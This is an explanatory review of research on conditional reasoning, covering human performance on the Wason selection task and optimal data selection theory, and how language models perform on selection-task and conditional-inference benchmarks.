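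Oaksford and Chater calculated the expected utility of turning each card when the goal is to catch violators. If turning a card has a utility of −0.1 and catching a violator has a utility of 5, then, averaged over a wide range of probabilities, the expected utility is 1.20 for checking someone who performs the regulated action and 1.03 for checking someone who doesn't meet the condition. It is −0.1 for each of the other two cards, because they can't reveal a violator.

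An experiment by Kris Kirby supports the explanation by goals. His participants, who had to enforce a minimum drinking age of 21, chose to check the 19-year-old 86% of the time, the 12-year-old 76% and the 4-year-old 71%. When they learned that they could lose their jobs for checking an innocent customer, the figures fell to 81%, 47% and 39%. Theories based on learned schemas or an innate cheat detector don't predict this pattern unless they also include probabilities and the consequences of errors. The explanation by goals therefore seems the best of the three, though people may still need learned or innate knowledge to recognize a violation.

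### Optimal data selection

If people choose sensibly when they enforce a rule, perhaps they also choose sensibly when they test one. Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that they do. Their example is the claim that eating tripe makes people sick. It makes sense to ask people who have eaten tripe how they feel, and to ask sick people whether they have eaten tripe. Asking healthy people what they have eaten could turn up a counterexample, but people rarely eat tripe, so nearly all of them will say they haven't had any.

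The formal version compares the hypothesis that q always follows p with the hypothesis that p and q are unrelated. Suppose someone thinks that the two hypotheses are equally likely, that p has a probability of 0.1, and that q has a probability of 0.1 when p is absent. Her uncertainty in bits is −Σ P log₂ P, summed over the two hypotheses. It is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when she is sure which hypothesis is true. The value of a card is how much she can expect turning it to reduce her uncertainty.

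For the p card, the calculation goes as follows.

1. If q always follows p, the back certainly shows q. If they are unrelated, it shows q with probability 0.1. The overall chance of finding q is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.
2. If she finds q, the probability that q always follows p rises to 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. Her remaining uncertainty is −0.91 log₂ 0.91 − 0.09 log₂ 0.09, or about 0.44 bits.
3. If she finds not-q, which has a probability of 0.45, the first hypothesis is false and no uncertainty remains.
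4. Her expected uncertainty after turning the card is 0.55 × 0.44 + 0.45 × 0, or 0.24 bits. The card is therefore worth 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 bits.

The same steps give the values of the other cards.

| Card | Possible find | Chance if q always follows p | Chance if unrelated | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | q | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.76 bits |
| q | p | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.16 bits |
| not-q | p | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 bits |
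| not-p | q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 bits |

Finding a p behind the not-q card would show that the rule is false, but the chance of that is only 5%. The q card can't show whether the rule is true or false, but turning it is more likely to shift a person's opinion of the rule noticeably. The best two cards to turn are therefore p and q. Ranking the cards by how useful they are to turn also matches how often people choose them. Across 34 abstract tasks with 845 participants, people chose p 89% of the time, q 62%, not-q 25% and not-p 16%.

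The ranking depends on p and q both being rare, which Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption. If p had a probability of 0.5 and nothing else changed, the not-q card would be worth 0.31 bits and the q card would still be worth 0.16. If q were common and p rare, the q card would lose most of its value and again fall behind not-q. Oaksford and Chater use this to explain matching bias. Most cards don't have a 2, so the consequent of "If A, then not 2" is common, and the 2 is better to turn than the 7.

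### Do people respond to rarity?

Oaksford and Chater defend the rarity assumption by pointing out that most words, such as "table", "car" and "gorilla", apply to few things. An A and a 2 are also fairly rare, but the early rule about vowels and even numbers is a problem for the assumption, because 5 of the 26 letters are vowels and half of all whole numbers are even. With these probabilities, the q card is worth about 0.02 bits and the not-q card about 0.10, so their theory predicts the logical answer, which hardly anyone gives. Oaksford and Chater reply that participants don't know which letters and numbers the experimenter drew from, so they fall back on their experience that most things are rare.

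That is possible, but it also keeps an awkward result from counting against the theory. In a later review, *Optimal data selection*, Oaksford and Chater report that a revised model fits 33 of the 34 abstract experiments acceptably. But they chose the probabilities of p and q separately for each experiment to give the best fit. A fairer test is to change how common p and q are and see whether people's choices change.

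Kirby varied how many numbers the antecedent covered, using cards with a number on one side and a plus or minus sign on the other. When the antecedent covered one number in 1,001, 49% of participants chose the not-q card. When it covered 1,000 of the 1,001, 73% did. Choices of the p card fell, as the theory predicts. But choices of the not-p card rose from 29% to 48%, although that card carries no information in either case. Oaksford and Chater explain this by assuming that people choose a card based on how useful it is relative to the others, and that they sometimes choose at random. People would then choose a useless card more often when the other cards are less useful. This explanation seems less convincing than the rest of their account.

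In 1997 Oaksford and colleagues let participants choose only between stacks of q and not-q cards, and varied how common q was. People chose more not-q cards when q was more common. The result held when all the stacks were the same size, so people weren't just favoring the smaller stack. Experiments with the full four cards were less successful. In one, which used rules about real life, people never chose not-q more often than q, however common the experimenters made p and q.

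Oberauer, Wilhelm and Rosas Diaz then ran three experiments in 1999, and two of them found no effect of probability. Oaksford and Chater object that in those two, the four cards came from a small random sample of a much larger pack, and participants had learned the proportions only for the larger pack. Oaksford and Wakefield repeated one of the experiments without the intermediate sample, showing people 40 cards one at a time in the right proportions, and found the predicted effects. So rarity seems to influence people's choices, at least when they see the frequencies directly, but the effect is too inconsistent to establish that rarity explains the original result.

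Researchers also disagree about what the task is. *From is to ought, and back* notes that the classical analysis takes the rule to be about the four cards only. Finding an A behind the 2 then reveals nothing about whether the A card or the 7 breaks the rule. Oaksford and Chater's calculation instead treats the cards as evidence about a general connection between p and q. If they are right, participants are giving a reasonable answer to a different question from the one the experimenter asked. In an older experiment, people had to test "All the triangles are black" on a box of 15 black shapes and a box of 15 white ones. Every participant asked to see all 15 white shapes. Oaksford and Chater attribute this to half of the shapes being black, but it may also have helped that the rule was so clearly about those 30 shapes.

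Supporters of mental models explain the common choices without probability. Ragni and colleagues favor a theory from 1970 in which people with no insight choose only cards that the rule mentions, those with partial insight consider all four cards and may add not-q, and those with complete insight choose only cards that could falsify the rule. To test theories that treat each card as a separate decision, they simulated every experiment 10,000 times with independent choices. Real participants' selections were more predictable than the simulated ones, so the choice of one card depends on the others. Of at least 15 theories, only two predicted how often people choose each common combination, and the insight theory fit better than the other, Klauer and colleagues' model, which combines inference with guessing.

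That result counts against the revised version of optimal data selection, which predicts the rate for each card separately. But Ragni and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not cover experiments involving probabilities. Kellen and Klauer, whose critique appears in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask (2020)*, object that the insight model often fails to fit the data and is "non-identifiable", meaning that different settings can fit the same results equally well.

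## Which cards do language models choose?

The first language models tested on the selection task made many mistakes, though often no more than people do. Like people, they usually did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. In a large 2026 comparison, the best models solved nearly every problem about a duty and well over half of those about things like letters and numbers. Some of their answers that were marked wrong may be correct.

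### Early models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems so that no model could have been trained on them. Some rules were realistic, some were arbitrary and some contained made-up words. They gave the problems to people and to five models, including Chinchilla, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both people and models had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would be right one time in six.

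All five models did better on the realistic rules than on the arbitrary ones, although for two of them the difference was only marginally significant. People did no better than chance overall, even when offered a bonus for good answers. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people, especially on realistic rules.

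Lampinen's team suggests two possible explanations for this advantage. Models may copy the mistakes in human-written text, or they may learn how the world usually works because that helps them predict text, and so reason best about familiar situations. Neither idea obviously explains why the PaLM 2 models sometimes did about as well with made-up words as with realistic rules. But the made-up problems also required somewhat different inferences, which makes the comparison less reliable.

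People's most common mistake was the usual one, choosing the p and q cards. The models made this mistake less often, and more often chose the not-p card with one of the two consequent cards. This difference depends partly on the scoring. The researchers divided the probability a model assigned to each answer by the probability it assigned to that answer after a neutral prompt, to correct for answers that are likely whatever the question. Without this correction, some models' errors looked more like people's, but the advantage on realistic rules remained, which makes that finding more dependable.

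Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, used the same kind of scoring on 350 problems. Their main tests covered four small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They compared social rules, such as "If people are driving, they must have a license", with other realistic rules, such as "If the plants are flowers, they must be fertilized". The models did better on the social rules but solved only about 30% of those problems, while people in earlier experiments solved 70% or more.

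The familiarity of a social rule made no detectable difference. People, too, can solve the task with an unfamiliar rule, like the one about cassava root. But the models also chose neither the p card nor the not-p card, which people almost never do. Seals and Shalin found much the same pattern in all four models and suspect a shared reasoning bias. They may be reading too much into it. Guessing alone would have given 17% correct, so these models could barely do the task, and their errors may reveal little about how a more capable model reasons.

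In 2023 one model did much better. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models the original problem about vowels and even numbers, ten times each. They also used a version that people find easier, in which a postal worker checks the rule that any letter to the USA needs a 90-cent stamp.

| Model | Vowels and even numbers | Postage |
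|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% |
| Claude 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Google Bard | 0% | 0% |

Only Llama 2 70B did better on the postage version, contrary to what the other two studies would suggest. The most likely reason is that the original problem was in the models' training data. Ten runs of a single question also can't show much about a whole kind of rule.

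Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that, across their twelve reasoning tasks, models mostly fail in ways that people don't. In their results on the original card problem, though, GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake in six of its ten answers, and Bard made it in all ten. Bard never made that mistake on the postage version. In one answer to that version, it correctly explained that the worker should turn over the letter with a 50-cent stamp and the letter to the USA, but then named only the letter to the USA.

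### Duties and descriptions

The most thorough test so far is *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which Hirohiko Abe and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote 160 problems, half with deontic rules and half with descriptive ones. A deontic example is "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door", and a descriptive one is that if a card has a multiple of 3 on one side, it has a musical instrument on the other. Each rule came in four versions, with "not" in the antecedent, the consequent, both or neither. A model could choose any number of cards, and an answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the two right cards.

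The team tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The first four in the table are reasoning models. The other five had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Deontic | Descriptive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% | 45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% | 38.7 |
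| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 28.7% | 30.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 5 |

Every model did better on deontic rules with every kind of prompt the team tried. The paper's text gives the largest difference as 41.2 points, but its results include the 45-point difference for Qwen3-14B. Many of the duties are as arbitrary as the one about the guard, so familiarity probably isn't what makes them easier.

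Asking the five non-reasoning models to think step by step had mixed effects. On deontic rules, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.5% to 83.8% but lowered Gemma 3 27B's from 77.5% to 62.5%. On descriptive rules, it lowered the scores of three of the five models, including Llama. So writing out reasoning isn't enough to solve the task, and the reasoning models' higher scores may come more from their training.

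Other recent studies had similar results. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, tested models on a wide range of tasks, including some deontic reasoning, and found them more rational in concrete situations than in abstract ones. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models generally did better than people on a modified selection task, though results varied with the model and the language. The open-weight models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of December 2026 would presumably score higher.

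### Do models choose the cards that the rule names?

Abe and colleagues conclude that the models' errors resemble matching bias more than confirmation bias. Gemma 3 27B is a good example. The table below shows how often it chose each card when the rule was descriptive, with 20 problems in each row.

| Rule | Correct | p | not-p | q | not-q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If p, then q | p, not-q | 100% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
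| If p, then not q | p, q | 100% | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| If not p, then q | not-p, not-q | 45% | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| If not p, then not q | not-p, q | 45% | 85% | 65% | 5% |

With the plain rule, Gemma never chose the not-q card, so it got every problem wrong. When the consequent contained "not", it chose almost the same cards, which were now the right answer to at least 18 of the 20 problems. Confirmation bias would have led it to switch from q to not-q. But when the rule began "If not p", Gemma, like people, chose the not-p card more often than the p card.

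The conclusion holds less well for the best models. On deontic rules, gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen3 models made almost no errors, so there are few to classify. The fourth reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, did show matching, wrongly choosing the q card in 45% of the plain deontic problems. But when the prompt included one solved example of each kind of rule, that rate fell to zero. Wason had much less success correcting his participants by showing them the counterexample.

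On descriptive rules, the reasoning models' errors run partly in the opposite direction. These are the choices of gpt-oss-120b.

| Rule | Correct | p | not-p | q | not-q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If p, then q | p, not-q | 100% | 40% | 0% | 95% |
| If p, then not q | p, q | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| If not p, then q | not-p, not-q | 5% | 100% | 10% | 95% |
| If not p, then not q | not-p, q | 0% | 100% | 90% | 45% |

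The model nearly always chose both of the correct cards. At least 20 of its 24 wrong answers included an extra card, usually one that the rule doesn't name. It added the not-p card in 8 of 20 problems with the plain rule, and the not-q card in 9 of 20 problems with "not" in both halves of the rule. The other three reasoning models also chose wrong cards more often when the rule didn't name them. Abe and colleagues mention this exception but give it little weight, because the models chose these cards much less often than the correct ones.

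A more charitable explanation is that the model took the instructions literally. In the usual version of the task, people learn that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sample prompt in the paper includes no such statement. Its rule is "If a symbol is a spiral, then the opposite side is a primary color", and the cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green. Under these instructions, the triangle card could have a spiral on its back. It would then break the rule, because the side opposite the spiral would be a triangle rather than a primary color. A careful reasoner should therefore turn over the triangle as well.

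A spiral behind the triangle would not break a rule that the opposite side is *not* a primary color. With rules of that form, gpt-oss-120b never chose the not-p card.

The same reading makes sense of a mistake that the paper describes as hard to interpret. The rule was that if a card doesn't show a musical note, there is no word for a feeling on its other side. The cards showed a musical note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the answer key requires the percent sign and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models added "Fast". But "Fast" isn't a musical note either, so the rule literally applies to that card too, and a word for a feeling on the back would break it.

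The explanation doesn't fit every result. When "not" is only in the antecedent, a literal reader would choose more extra cards than gpt-oss-120b did. Seals and Shalin also told models what kind of thing was on the back of each card, and it didn't help, though their models were far weaker. Still, it would be easy to add the missing sentence to the prompt and see whether the extra choices disappear.

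If they do, part of the advantage on deontic rules would disappear as well. Nobody expects a card for a rainy day to have a sunny day on its back, so the deontic problems are less open to this reading. The cards also differ in how they express negation. Some deontic cards state it outright, such as "Document not filed", while a descriptive card might show a bicycle as an example of something that isn't a musical instrument. Evans and colleagues reported that explicit negations remove matching bias in people. The models score higher on deontic rules, but it isn't yet clear how much of this comes from the rules being about duties.

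### Would optimal data selection mark the same answers correct?

In all these scores, the logical answer counts as correct. Oaksford and Chater would object that p and q are often the better cards to turn if the rule is meant to hold in general.

Their calculation gives different answers for different rules in the same set of problems. One rule is about multiples of 3 and musical instruments, and its cards show 9, 11, a violin and a bicycle. If a third of the numbers are multiples of 3, 5% of the cards with other numbers have an instrument on the back, and the rule is as likely to hold as not, then turning the violin is expected to give about 0.28 bits of information and turning the bicycle about 0.19. The best pair under these assumptions is 9 and the violin. Gemma 3 27B chose that pair, which is wrong according to the answer key.

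Another rule links prime numbers to lowercase letters. If four numbers in ten are prime and half of the other numbers have a lowercase letter on the back, the uppercase card gives about 0.24 bits of information and the lowercase card only about 0.02. Here the most informative choice is also the logically correct one.

A model that picks the cards the rule names should pick them equally often with both rules, while a model that picks informative cards should pick the named cards much less often with the rule about letters. The published figures average over all the rules, so they can't be used to tell which of these a model is doing.

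A direct test would vary how common p and q are and hold everything else constant, as Kirby did with people. The four studies above that reported models' individual choices or scores (Lampinen and colleagues, Seals and Shalin, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, and Abe and colleagues) did not vary rarity. Researchers could easily do so by telling a model how many cards in a thousand have each feature and checking whether its choice shifts between the q card and the not-q card.

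Until someone does this, the logical answer is a reasonable standard for these prompts. In the prompt that Abe's team published, the model must choose which of four cards to flip to verify the rule, without flipping more than required. This suggests that the rule is about those four cards. However, a high score is not evidence that a model is good at deciding what to investigate.

### Devising a test

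Choosing what to test is harder when the options aren't given. Wason studied this in 1960, before he devised the selection task. He told 29 people that 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, which was that the numbers must increase. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one followed the rule. Someone who suspects "numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" without learning that the guess is wrong. Only six people got the rule right on their first attempt, though 21 eventually found it.

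In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test for language models. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, the triple 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "all positive", "contains a prime" and "non-increasing". The model states its best guess of the rule, proposes a triple, learns whether that triple follows the hidden rule, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. It succeeds if any of its guesses is right.

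The researchers counted the proposed triples that contradicted the model's current guess and those that fitted it. A ratio of contradicting to fitting triples below 1 means the model mostly proposed triples that fitted. The researchers also tried prompting the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test that triple. The table gives results for five of the eleven setups, with 80 games each.

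| Model | Success, basic prompt | Success, opposites prompt | Ratio, basic prompt | Ratio, opposites prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 33% | 36% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 41% | 61% | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With the basic prompt, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning off to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every ratio was below 1. All of GPT-4o's successes with the basic prompt came on its first guess, before it had proposed a triple, so it apparently learned nothing useful from its tests.

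The opposites prompt helped in ten of the eleven setups and made no difference in the other. It raised average success from 42% to 55% in the six setups with reasoning and from 19% to 25% in the five without. A different prompt, which asked models to look for two complementary rules at once, helped all six reasoning setups but lowered the average for the others. The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, averages the two prompts over the reasoning setups only.

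The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on its own games under the opposites prompt. This training improved its results with the basic prompt and also in mathematics. When the researchers told it that an answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times, it solved 60% of a set of competition problems, up from 33% before the training. The gain for the larger Qwen3-32B was small and not statistically significant.

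Jhaveri and colleagues call the models' preference for fitting triples confirmation bias, and they find that models with higher ratios tend to succeed more often. But this preference can't fully explain failure. Turning on reasoning made all three Qwen3 models succeed more often, even though they became less likely to test a triple that contradicted their guess. The opposites prompt also improved QwQ-32B's results while barely changing its ratio.

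It is also debatable whether the preference is a bias. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a triple that fits one's guess can still prove the guess wrong, if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. For example, if a model guesses "all positive" when the rule is "all prime numbers", the triple 4, 6, 8 fits the guess but gets the answer "no", which refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the point but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. However, several are narrow, including "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". For such rules, testing triples that fit the guess may be sensible.

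The results also aren't directly comparable with those of Wason's participants, who could choose when to guess and learned at once whether they were right. The models had to guess in every round and received no feedback on their guesses.

Some models did both tasks, which makes comparing the tasks more informative. In the selection task with descriptive rules, Qwen3-32B chose the consequent card that could falsify the rule 90% of the time. In the number game, with reasoning on and the basic prompt, about one in eight of the triples it proposed contradicted its own guess. The selection task supplies both the rule and the falsifying card, while the number game requires the model to come up with a rule and a case that might refute it. A high score on the selection task is poor evidence that a model will do this.

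## Can language models tell valid conditional inferences from invalid ones?

The best models can now tell which of the four standard conditional inferences are valid, especially if they reason before they answer. They are less reliable when a conditional contains a word like "must" or another conditional.

This is a recent change. Debray (2023), in *Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Meta's 66-billion-parameter model OPT could not accurately predict whether MP, MT, AC and DA were valid. Yet for most sentence types in the study, OPT accepted the inferences about as often as people did.

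### Twenty-nine models in 2024

Holliday and colleagues asked each model whether we can infer a conclusion, such as "Mary wasn't at the wedding", from the premises. They wrote one example of each inference pattern by hand and produced nineteen more with the help of other models, mostly Claude 2. Another twenty used made-up words, as in "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that knowledge of the world couldn't help. For inferences with two premises, they also tried the premises in reverse order.

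The scores below cover only inferences that are uncontroversially valid or invalid, including the four standard conditional inferences and some that use "or", "must" and "might". Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 88.7% |
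| Claude 3 Opus | 74.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 57.3% | 74.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.2% | 70.3% |
| Code Llama 13B | 45.3% | 53.5% |

Chain of thought helped all twenty-nine models. Showing them solved examples first made no significant difference overall, perhaps because the examples were about "and" and "or".

The top scores probably understate how well the best models handled "if". Almost all the models accepted two fallacies about "must" and "might". Suppose your keys must be upstairs or downstairs. It doesn't follow that they must be upstairs or that they must be downstairs, since you may not know which. And if they might be upstairs and might be downstairs, it doesn't follow that they might be in both places. These two patterns made up about an eighth of the questions, so a model that always accepted them and got everything else right would score about 87%.

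Models mostly gave similar answers to the ordinary sentences and the made-up ones (correlation 0.85), which suggests that they were responding to the form of the argument. Replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" made little difference. Asking whether the argument was "logically valid" led some models to accept fewer fallacies, but some also accepted fewer valid inferences, so this wording seems to have made models stricter but not much better at logic.

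### Contraposition and the soaked match

Two other patterns are valid for the material conditional, but people reject them. Contraposition goes from "if p then q" to "if not-q then not-p". On a day of light drizzle, it's reasonable to say, "If it's raining, it's not raining hard." By contraposition, if it's raining hard, it's not raining, which is absurd. Read as material conditionals, the two sentences are equivalent, because each rules out only the possibility that it's raining hard.

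Contraposition looks a lot like modus tollens, but modus tollens also has not-q as a premise. Someone who learns that it's raining hard will give up the conditional, as in the example of Arthur and the Edinburgh train.

The other pattern, strengthening the antecedent, adds a condition to the "if" clause, like the gasoline in the tea. If a match will light when struck, it doesn't follow that it will light if it is soaked in water and then struck.

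The models that Holliday and colleagues tested largely rejected both patterns, as people do. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the models weren't treating "if" as the material conditional. The test included sentences designed to make the patterns look invalid, and a model could reject those examples just because their conclusions are absurd.

The result affects how benchmarks should be scored. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the soaked match as an example of the strict rules that conditional reasoning should follow. A benchmark built on that rule would penalize a model for doubting that a wet match will light, and training a model on its answers would teach it to reason incorrectly. *In Defence of the Material Conditional*, among others, disputes that this reasoning is incorrect, but a benchmark based on that view should at least be labeled as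 such.

### A conditional inside a conditional

The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1985 that even modus ponens (MP) can fail when the consequent is itself a conditional. In Holliday and colleagues' version of his example, the Lakers have a 60% chance of winning a basketball championship, the Warriors 35% and the Celtics 5%.

1. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. This is certain, because there are only three teams.
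2. The Warriors won't win. This is 65% likely.
3. So, by MP, if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

But the Lakers fail to win in 40% of cases, and the Celtics win in only 5%, so the conclusion has a probability of 5/40, or 12.5%. If the inference were p-valid, the conclusion would be at least 65% likely.

Not everyone agrees that this refutes modus ponens. On the material reading, the conclusion means only that the Lakers or the Celtics will win, which is 65% likely. Other philosophers defend modus ponens by arguing that the inner conditional changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion.

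The models were given a description of the teams' relative chances and asked whether it follows that the conclusion is *likely*, which avoids much of this dispute. When they had to answer at once, the models that did best on the other inferences all answered yes. Chain of thought helped a lot, but most of them still answered yes surprisingly often.

Holliday and colleagues suggest that models learn modus ponens from simple sentences and then extend it to everything that looks similar. This is plausible, as few texts discuss the exceptions. Alternatively, a model may read that the Warriors probably won't win and treat this as settled, which would make its conclusion correct. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by leaving out the nested conditional and asking how likely the Celtics are to win if the Lakers don't.

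### Equivalent questions, different answers

Extending a rule too far can also make a model contradict itself. Suppose that if Mary was at the wedding, Sue must have been there. If we learn only that Sue *might not* have been there, we can't conclude that Mary wasn't there, because Sue may still have come. Some models got this right, but the same models concluded that Mary wasn't there when the premise was that it's *not the case that Sue must* have been there, which means the same thing.

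These models also accepted that "might not" and "not must" imply each other. Their answers are therefore inconsistent, because whatever follows from one also follows from the other. The likely cause is that only the "not must" version has the surface form of MT, with a "not" placed in front of the consequent.

GPT-4 models made the same mistake with "or". To test whether the contradiction arose from asking the questions in separate conversations, Holliday and colleagues put three related questions to the leading models in a single conversation, trying all six possible orders. The models still contradicted themselves much of the time, and how often depended strongly on the order. A single answer from one of these models was therefore a poor guide to how it would answer an equivalent question.

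Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that models have similar trouble reasoning about duties. "If an action is obligatory, it is permitted" and "if an action isn't permitted, it isn't obligatory" state the same rule, but even the best models they tested often failed to treat them alike.

In a newer test, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked twenty-nine models questions that use the word "probably". For example, they told the models that Ashwin will be at a party if Savir is, and that Savir will probably be there, then asked whether Ashwin will probably be there. They turned off written reasoning wherever they could. The first two columns below are for plain questions, such as "Is it true that...?", and the last two give accuracy on negated ones.

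| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected | "Is it incorrect/invalid...?" | "Is it not correct/not valid...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% | 92% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% | 78% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% | 79% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73% | 89% | 70% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% | 63% | 30% |

The collapse in the last column probably has little to do with logic. In ordinary English, someone who answers "yes" to "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" usually means that it *is* correct, but in the answer key, "yes" means that it is not correct. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

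The plain questions are more informative. Sonnet accepted nearly every valid inference but also about a third of the invalid ones, so its high score on valid inferences partly reflects a tendency to answer yes. Only ten of the twenty-nine models judged more than half of the valid inferences and more than half of the invalid ones correctly on the plain questions, though many of the others were very small.

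### Logical form and the probability of the text

Since language models learn by predicting text, we might expect them to do best on questions with predictable wording. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, compared the effects of predictability and logical form. They took four valid inferences, two with "if" (MP and MT) and two with "or", and paired each with a matching fallacy. They wrote all eight in three versions, one plain, one with "it's certain that" and one with "it's possible that". They then filled each of these 24 forms with 1,000 sets of names and activities to make 24,000 questions. A typical premise is "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book."

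They tested ten open-weight models on these questions and collected 710 answers from people. They also gave a sample of 2,000 questions to Gemini 1.5 Pro and to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The table shows accuracy, so a high figure for AC or DA means that the fallacy was usually rejected. For Llama and Mixtral, the two open-weight models in the table, the figure is the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

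| | MP | MT | AC | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.3% | 51.5% | 66.1% | 78.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.3% | 2.3% | 64.8% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 91.9% | 99.1% | 63.8% |
| o1 | 100% | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |

People did best on MP, as did many of the models. But people accepted AC more than three-quarters of the time, far more often than any model in the table. They were told to answer quickly, which may have made them more careless.

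All of o1's errors came from questions with "certain", and some of those errors may have been correct answers. In the MT version, one premise is that if it's uncertain whether Jane is watching a show, John is certainly reading a book. The other is that it's uncertain whether John is reading. It follows only that we are certain whether Jane is watching, and we could be certain that she isn't. The correct answer to whether Jane is certainly watching is therefore "no", but the answer key has "yes". The scores imply that o1 answered "yes" only about a third of the time on these questions. The same flaw would lower the scores of people and other models, and may partly explain why people and every model except Mistral 7B did worst with "certain".

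To measure how predictable a question was, Wang and Shi used its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words or word pieces in the question, and p is the probability the model gives each one after seeing those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the next word or word piece is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options.

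Language models were slightly more accurate when perplexity was lower (the correlation was −0.09). For the valid inferences, a statistical model that combined perplexity, the type of inference and the wording ("certain", "possible" or plain) explained 34% of the variation in accuracy. Most of that presumably came from the type of inference and the wording, since the correlation with perplexity was so weak. Accounting for differences between the language models raised the total to 54%.

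One reason for caution is that the questions all came from a few templates, so their perplexity didn't vary much. Wang and Shi therefore made another set with nonsense words, which raised perplexity from about 10 to about 30. Accuracy barely changed for many of the forms, making their conclusion more convincing.

However, the perplexity of a question doesn't measure how common its form of argument is in the training data. People probably write far more examples of modus ponens than of modus tollens. So the effect of logical form could come from how often each form appears in that data, and doesn't show that a model recognizes validity.

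*Position* (2025) takes this idea further for models trained only to produce plausible text. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," such a model continues with "Ann had lunch", which is AC. The paper reports that the model uses the same internal circuits as when the conclusion does follow. It argues that we shouldn't call the result a fallacy, because nothing shows that the model was aiming at valid conclusions. That seems fair for a model that is only continuing a text, but less so for a chatbot that has been asked whether a conclusion follows.

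### Which logic do reasoning models follow?

More recent reasoning models make few clear mistakes on simple inferences. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on twenty problems for each of ten inference patterns. All four accepted MP and MT every time. They also rejected every inference that both logic and common sense reject, such as the one from "It is raining" to "It is raining and it is cold." The test didn't include AC or DA, but o1 had already rejected both every time.

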